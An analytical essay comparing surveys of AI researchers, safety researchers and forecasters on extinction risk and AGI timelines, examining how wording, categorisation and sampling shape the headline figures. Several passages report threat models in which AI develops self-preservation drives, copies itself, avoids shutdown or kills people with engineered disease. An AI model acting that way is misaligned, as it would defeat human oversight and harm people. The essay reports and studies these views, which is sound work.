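The table leaves out most of the categories. In the full list, existential risk came 16th. The percentages in that list add up to about 137% because many answers were counted in more than one category. So 3.4% is the share of people who mentioned existential risk when asked for their main worry, and some of them also mentioned something else.

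The low response rate probably doesn't explain the result. Even if researchers whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be only about 6.6%.

How the team drew its categories matters more. It filed an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, although AI Impacts' questions treat permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. Another respondent feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, was coming before anyone was ready "in terms of safety", and that answer went under safety. Someone could reasonably combine existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment into one category of fears about powerful AI. It would contain up to 12% of the answers, possibly more than malicious use. (The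 exact share depends on how many answers sat in two of these categories at once.)

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. This seems to conflict with the second half of her title, "Our survey suggests not". But other worries can be grouped too, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Under any grouping, most researchers named a worry other than powerful AI escaping human control.

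### Asking for worries instead of forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL used an open question partly because they object to AI Impacts asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. It also chooses the subject for them. A researcher who thinks the real problem is that a few companies control the field can't say so when the only answer allowed is a percentage. The results then hide how varied researchers' views are and how unsure they are. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed.

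They are right that a forecasting question fixes the subject in advance. The AI Impacts extinction questions could not have shown that 5% of researchers would name hype as their main worry. The complaint about diversity is weaker, because Grace and colleagues published the full distribution of answers, from zero to very high. Quoting only the median leaves out that variation, just as quoting only the 3% leaves out the variation in the UCL results. The open question also misses information, because a respondent who thinks extinction has a 5% chance but worries more about jobs will write about jobs, and the survey won't record that estimate.

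The UCL team's interests show in its work, just as AI Impacts' do. The team studies responsible innovation. It presents its 3% figure as correcting the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" and concludes that policymakers should work on present harms instead of speculating about future ones. That conclusion also assumes that governments should give each risk attention in proportion to how many researchers name it first.

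### How both headlines can be true

In the AI Impacts survey, about half the respondents gave extinction or something comparably bad at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. Even so, people on each side of the debate cite one survey to discredit the other.

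| Researchers | Chance each gives to extinction from AI | Main worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |
| 20 | 10% | Malicious use or jobs |
| 30 | 5% | Misinformation or misuse |
| 47 | 1% or less | Bias, privacy, hype and other things |

A journalist could accurately report that "Half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction" or that "Only 3% of AI researchers name extinction as their biggest worry", depending on whether they asked these researchers for a probability or for their main worry. Of the 53 researchers who see at least a 5% chance, fifty do not name extinction as their biggest worry.

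The second headline would be the same whether the other 97 researchers all put the chance of extinction at zero or all put it at 20%. If all we know is that 3 of the 100 named extinction as their main worry, the number who are worried about it to some degree could be anything from 3 to 100.

The UCL survey contains an example of this gap. It asked an open question and also gave respondents a list of possible harms, from which they could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, 8.8% of answers mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy. Far more researchers care about privacy than mentioned it in the open question. Ticking a box takes little effort, so 65% may overstate how many care about it much, but the difference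 is still sixteenfold.

It is less obvious why someone who really believed in a 5% chance of extinction would write about fake news. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation could plausibly cause. Perhaps worry depends less on expected deaths than on how near and certain a harm is, and researchers can already see fake videos. Some respondents may also have taken "AI" to mean the systems they work with, whereas AI Impacts had asked about the effects of future advances.

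In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that until recently his "anxiety of choice" was climate change. He nevertheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because he didn't know how worried he should be and the stakes were so high. A survey asking for his greatest fear would have missed his concern about AI.

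A more sceptical explanation is that many researchers who write "5%" don't believe it in any way that affects them. They may pick a low round number to avoid ruling extinction out. Axios observed that even at the companies, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. I think this is the best argument for the claim that most researchers aren't worried. If half the field felt, day to day, that AI had a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, more than 3% would presumably have brought it up. The UCL result is therefore decent evidence that extinction does not preoccupy most AI researchers, and a reason to doubt claims that half the field is frightened.

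Neither question measures how worried respondents are. Two people who both answer 5% can feel very differently about that probability, and one person's main worry may trouble them less than another person's fourth-ranked worry. The questions also don't show whether respondents want anyone to act on the risk. To find out how many researchers are worried about extinction, a survey would have to ask them to rate how much it and other risks worry them on the same scale.

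### Whether extinction is a fringe concern

The 3% figure reached a larger audience in April 2026, when Elizabeth Gibney cited it in a *Nature* article, "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" Six days later, the website Intelligibberish published an article headlined *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The headline changed "worry most" to "worry", which makes the other 97% look unconcerned. The article also described the 3% as a share of "the people actually building the systems", although more than three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. It later acknowledged that someone can think catastrophic risk is worth studying and still rank it well below misinformation.

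The 3.4% figure doesn't show that extinction is a fringe concern in the field, as people who quote it often conclude, because no worry got a large share. Even the most common, malicious use, came up in only about one answer in ten. By the same standard, inequality (3.8%), privacy (4.0%) and perhaps bias (4.5%) would also be fringe concerns, and environmental harm (1.3%) even more so. Few of the people who use the figure to argue against talk of extinction would accept that. More than twice as many respondents named existential risk as said that nothing worried them.

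The categories also group worries by cause, not by how many people might die. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that, in private conversations about the risk that worried them most, almost all of the AI leaders named a killer pathogen that someone makes with AI's help. In the UCL survey, that answer would most naturally count as malicious use. Most people who wrote about malicious use probably had something smaller in mind, and the UCL team quotes one respondent who explicitly dismissed rogue superintelligence. But Karanam notes that few respondents described specific uses, so nobody can tell how many were thinking of mass death.

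A concern is fringe if most people in a field reject or dismiss it, and other survey questions have tested this more directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's small survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Between a third and a half of AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the concern is fringe. They fit better with a field in which many people accept that the danger is possible but focus on other things.

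General optimism about AI doesn't show that researchers are unworried about extinction either. Among the UCL respondents, 54% said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% that the two were about equal, and 9% that the risks were greater. But O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high benefits and high risks. Someone in that group could think that AI is good on balance and also that it might end in disaster.

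Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as a concern (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%), but Karanam found no such difference between academia and industry. So the 3% partly reflects how many researchers expected very powerful AI, and that number could change quickly.

The answers are now more than two years old. The paper is dated March 2026 and the *Nature* article appeared a month later, but the respondents answered in June and July 2024. As Tech Brew pointed out when the first results came out, that was before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. It was also long before the public warnings of September 2026. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received the Fields Medal, gave up research mathematics for AI safety, partly because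 he feared that AI could kill everyone. By November Sandle was describing unease about the pace of development as "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". People can be uneasy about the pace without fearing extinction, and the share of researchers who would name existential risk first today could be well above 3% or about the same.

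## The claim that experts are too divided for any consensus

About half of the researchers in one survey gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance, and about 3% in another named it as their main worry. People who see these numbers quoted against each other may conclude that experts have no common view. Individual estimates do cover almost the full range. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks it is effectively zero.

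Differences between groups of experts support the claim better than disagreement between two outspoken people does. The groups' typical views are very different, so the answer depends on which group is asked. This has been true for more than a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research at around 7%.

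### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

To find the beliefs behind such gaps, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated nine statements on a five-point scale. The statements reflect objections that researchers make, because Field drew them from 42 interviews in which AI researchers responded to the usual arguments for existential risk.

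Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They also wanted AGI to arrive later.

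Safety researchers disagreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average agreement was 1.57 on the five-point scale, where 3 is neutral, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But every average that Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge.

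Beliefs can form two clusters without researchers splitting into two camps. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread along a line from one outlook to the other, with most near the middle. Academics' average answers to the three "tool" statements were all close to neutral, which could mean either that many were undecided or that they were split into two opposed camps of similar size.

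Many respondents hardly knew the arguments in question. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as keeping itself running, and it is basic to most arguments that AI could cause extinction. For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems as they become more capable than people, the share was 58%. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

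Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Other links were weaker. For example, knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). People who were already worried may also have been more likely to read up on the subject.

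Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and the average answer was above neutral among academics, industry staff and safety researchers alike. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### Disagreement among safety researchers

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on preventing extinction and comparable disasters. Before the February 2026 meeting, its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among published AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

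The 25% figure is easy to misreport. The question didn't mention AI, so it covered every cause, and one respondent's estimate came mostly from other dangers, such as nuclear war. Another respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

In the comments under the published results, one critic complained of an echo chamber. He said the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by central figures who hold those ideas, poll them, and then announce that leaders in AI safety agree. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter objected that a gathering of this size mixes the field's few real leaders with many other people. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects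 people who take it seriously, but replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. He said his main lesson from the survey was how widely the attendees' views ranged.

The critic was mostly concerned with the survey's results on spending priorities, but his point applies to the risk estimates too. With different guests, the median could have been far from 25%. The choice of guests is less likely to explain the spread of answers, because inviting like-minded people should narrow it. A quarter of respondents said 14% or less, a quarter said 50% or more, and the highest answer was 95%.

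The results of older surveys of safety researchers also depended on who was asked and how the questions were worded. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 replied, an unusually high 56%. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Nine months later Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people, many of them at the same organisations. One was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median of the 44 replies was 30%.

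Bensinger's survey drew the higher number even though Clarke and colleagues asked a broader question, which also covered deliberate misuse of AI. Part of the explanation is that MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the earlier one. In Bensinger's survey, the median answer was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. The format may also have mattered. Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal, while Bensinger let respondents write any number.

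Bensinger's other question was about too little technical safety research. He had publicly predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. Of the 19 respondents who most closely fitted that description, 11 (58%) did.

Safety researchers also disagree about what the danger is. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among five scenarios and "other". The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers were often far from the median, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The similar medians therefore don't show that researchers agreed all five were about equally likely.

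### Forecasters who failed to persuade one another

Experts might agree more if they had to listen to one another's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease, from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and could win prizes for explaining their reasons well in writing. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

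Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive counted as extinction. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, and might only have to succeed once.

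The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). The ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI as the only subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

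The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would usually be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would on average narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 percentage points. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

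The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 (sceptics 90%, the worried group 88%). The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Their main disagreement was about speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450 (median dates).

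The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants reasoned from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. These assumptions are hard to check by 2030. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts disputes about AI risk by type, also finds that facts are rarely the main source of disagreement. About 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and 19% concerned facts.

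The Forecasting Research Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their answers don't show how many experts hold either view. Its LEAP panel wasn't selected for disagreement. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panelists forecast the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

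Two experts can therefore agree on how dangerous each of these worlds would be but give very different overall estimates because they disagree about which one is coming. This explains only part of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, so the experts' estimate was still six times higher.

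### Which estimates can be compared

| Group | Date | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| Safety and governance researchers, Clarke and colleagues | Aug 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | Any time | 10% |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, Bensinger's survey | May 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | Any time | 30% |
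| Summit attendees | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, tournament | Oct 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | Oct 2022 | Same | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, tournament | Oct 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | Oct 2022 | Same | 2100 | 2.13% |
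| Worried group, adversarial collaboration | May 2023 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, adversarial collaboration | May 2023 | Same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI experts, Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

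The figures in the last column come from different questions. They are directly comparable only within the tournament and within the adversarial collaboration, where both groups forecast the same outcome for the same year.

A few other rows come close. LEAP's experts and the tournament's AI experts estimated the probability of the same catastrophe by the same year, but only LEAP's experts had to assume a particular speed of AI progress. Someone who answers 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress presumably has an overall estimate between the two. The typical LEAP expert in 2026 therefore looks less worried than the tournament's AI experts did in 2022, when their median was 12%, despite nearly four years of rapid progress in AI. The most likely reason is that the two groups are made up of different people.

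AI Impacts got a median of 5% and the Summit organisers got 25%, using similarly worded questions with time horizons about 23 years apart. The Summit question also counted causes other than AI, but these probably don't explain a fivefold difference. Even the nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%.

The estimate from Saeri and colleagues is one of the highest in the table, and it has the lowest threshold, a million deaths. Killing 10% of humanity would mean about 800 times as many deaths.

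Asking a chatbot for the expert view will hide most of this variation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models to estimate the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts.

### Do safety researchers know more, or did they start out worried?

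Safety researchers tend to give higher estimates than other experts. They may know more, because they have spent years on arguments that many of Field's respondents had barely heard of. Or perhaps people who were already worried became safety researchers, while those who found the arguments weak chose other work. Selection can affect other AI researchers too, because someone who thinks the field might kill everyone has a reason to leave it.

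Some of these groups show signs of selection. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The adversarial collaboration drew its worried group from suggestions by staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in that movement. Non-experts can also give high estimates, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did even before the talk began.

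If safety researchers are more worried because they know more, teaching other people what they know should raise those people's estimates. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three warning about technology and one an ordinary magazine article about AI, and their opinions barely changed. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test. The adversarial collaboration was a much better one, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the sceptics' estimates still hardly changed. Most of them were generalists, though, so we still don't know how a machine learning researcher would respond to the same material.

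Track records give some support to the idea that AI experts know more than superforecasters, at least about AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but on four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI doing what it did in July 2025, when it reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so we can't yet use these results to decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

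A better test would follow people over time. Researchers could ask several thousand machine learning students to estimate the risk before they choose a speciality, and again five years later. If the future safety researchers were already far more worried than their classmates, selection would explain most of the gap. If they started out with similar estimates and became more worried while working on safety, the cause would be either what they learned or the influence of new colleagues. To separate those two, the study's organisers could offer randomly chosen machine learning researchers several paid months to study the arguments on their own, away from the safety community, and compare them with researchers who got no offer. Surveying people who have left safety research would also help, since a poll of the field's leaders misses anyone who studied the arguments and stopped believing them.

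Even if selection explained the whole gap, safety researchers could be right, because a person's reason for entering a field doesn't make their estimate wrong. But their agreement would be weaker evidence, since we learn little when people who joined a field because they shared an opinion still share it years later.

### How much the experts do agree on

Experts' estimates of how likely AI is to cause extinction vary too widely to count as a consensus. In the 2022 tournament, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%.

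Experts agree much more about whether the risk deserves work, so the claim that they are too divided for any consensus is an overstatement. Only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and people in industry disagreed with that statement more strongly than academics did. The 78% who said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks would pass a 75% cut-off for consensus, but the survey was small and had a low response rate.

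The tournament's results on spending are more surprising. Participants decided how to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that AI experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share of the money and the time, although the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1%. They may have thought AI was getting too little attention compared with other threats. When the superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these threats, they ranked nuclear weapons slightly ahead of AI in their final answers.

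Experts and superforecasters also agree more about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP forecasts, the median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster estimated 70%, and the public 35%. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

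Similar medians don't show how many members of each group agree, so these forecasts are weaker evidence of consensus than a vote on a statement. But they do show that two groups can differ eightfold in their forecasts of extinction and still have nearly equal expectations of serious harm.

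## The claim that experts expect human-level and self-improving AI soon

Forecasts of extinction depend heavily on when people expect very capable AI. One side of the debate says experts expect AI to match humans within a few years, while the other says experts agree that today's methods will never produce human-level AI.

People who follow AI closely often give early dates. Before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, the median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. AI Impacts' far larger survey of published AI researchers produced two later dates, 69 years apart.

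### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In October 2023, 1,714 respondents to an AI Impacts survey estimated when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues used their answers to calculate a 50% chance of this by 2047. They also calculated a 50% chance of machines being able to do every job by 2116, using 774 answers to a question about occupations instead of tasks.

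This makes little sense. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were only about what would be feasible. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but point out some differences between the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Picturing the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the question on tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

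Survey data can be used to argue that researchers expect human-level AI fairly soon, by citing 2047, or that they don't, by citing 2116. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalysed the data, found that people have reported the earlier date, which is for tasks, far more widely.

### How three answers become a date

Possibly nobody in the survey answered "2047". Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and wrote a probability for each. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gave every respondent a probability for every year, and averaged the curves:

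P(t) = [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)] ÷ n

Here P₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that machines will have reached the milestone by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which the average, P(t), reaches 50%.

An average like this can hide a split. Suppose half of a group is sure that machines will be able to do every job by 2040, and the other half is sure they won't before 2200. The average is then 50% for the 160 years in between, although nobody thinks the odds are even. The answers on occupations looked somewhat like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one big cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another near 100%. The average doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority who think full automation very unlikely pull it down.

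The choice of curve matters less. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so can match two of a person's three points exactly but often miss the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, and the overall results hardly changed. They changed much more when he combined the questions on tasks and occupations and took the median respondent's probability instead of the mean. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises against quoting any single year, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

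The framing effect also shows in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting.

| What machines can do | Median time to a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years | Median chance within the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

On the least favourable wording, the median researcher saw a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2073.

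The dates also moved quickly. The date for tasks moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts had added four publication venues in 2023, but this doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The date for occupations went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023.

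### Groups that expect it sooner

| Group | When asked | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| Same survey | Oct 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Same survey | Oct 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Followers of the AI Digest | Around the start of 2025 | Every task | 2030 |
| Summit attendees | Feb 2026 | Over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |

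The Summit organisers set an easier milestone than AI Impacts did, since machines could fail at almost a tenth of roles and still count as AGI. Attendees agreed fairly well. The middle half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and 73% put at least a 50% chance on AGI by 2035. With a 70% cut-off for consensus, the claim that experts expect AGI within ten years was true of this group in February 2026. But people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to devote their careers to its dangers, so the organisers probably invited few of them. Several attendees said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had covered only work done on a computer.

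The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, used AI Impacts' definition in a forecasting contest and got a date 17 years earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the contest's 421 participants came mostly through the website's newsletter and posts on X. Many were early in their careers. Three quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction, a much larger share than among published researchers.

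These forecasters did well on some questions about 2025. They expected the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to be 40% by the end of the year, and it was 40.7%. But they expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, so the results don't help us choose between the two views.

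Company leaders give the earliest dates, but they are predicting different things. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which doesn't require robots that can do physical work. In August 2025 he had said that AGI might take five to ten years, so his estimate moved several years closer in little more than a year. On 25 November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men have seen unpublished work, but they also have a company to promote, and the views of two executives at one firm don't show what experts in general believe.

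The 2024 UCL survey is sometimes relevant to this argument because the researchers asked whether AGI is inevitable. The question doesn't specify a date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 can both answer yes.

### The 23% that wasn't a probability

LEAP's 23% figure for "rapid" progress by 2030 is a forecast of the share of the panel that will vote for that scenario in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. An expert who is almost certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Even so, some people cite the figure as evidence against the company leaders, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself contrasted it with the much bolder forecasts of people like Hassabis.

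The best answer to the LEAP question also depends on how the institute scores it. The expert who thinks rapid progress 23% likely should forecast a 36% vote for it only because the institute penalises the square of the error. If it penalised the plain size of the error, the expert should answer 20%, the vote to expect if progress isn't rapid, because that case is more likely. Few people filling in a long questionnaire would have worked this out.

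The panelists also had to assume the future would be classed as slow, moderate or rapid, with no option for "none of these". Even the slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. An expert who expected less than that could only forecast votes for "slow". The 23% therefore doesn't measure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

### The claim that current methods won't reach AGI

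People who make the opposite claim usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025).

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described three quarters of one survey's respondents as "scientists" and replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also replaced current approaches with language models. Current approaches also include systems that learn by trial and error and systems that control robots, so someone could doubt that language models alone will reach AGI but think that a combination of existing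 methods will.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If only 31% answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would represent about 110 people, compared with 361 if everyone answered. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may also have stronger opinions about it than those who skip them.

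Many of the society's members have worked on symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules of logic instead of learning patterns from data. Of those who answered the question on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. The group's doubts that scaling up current methods would be enough are therefore not surprising.

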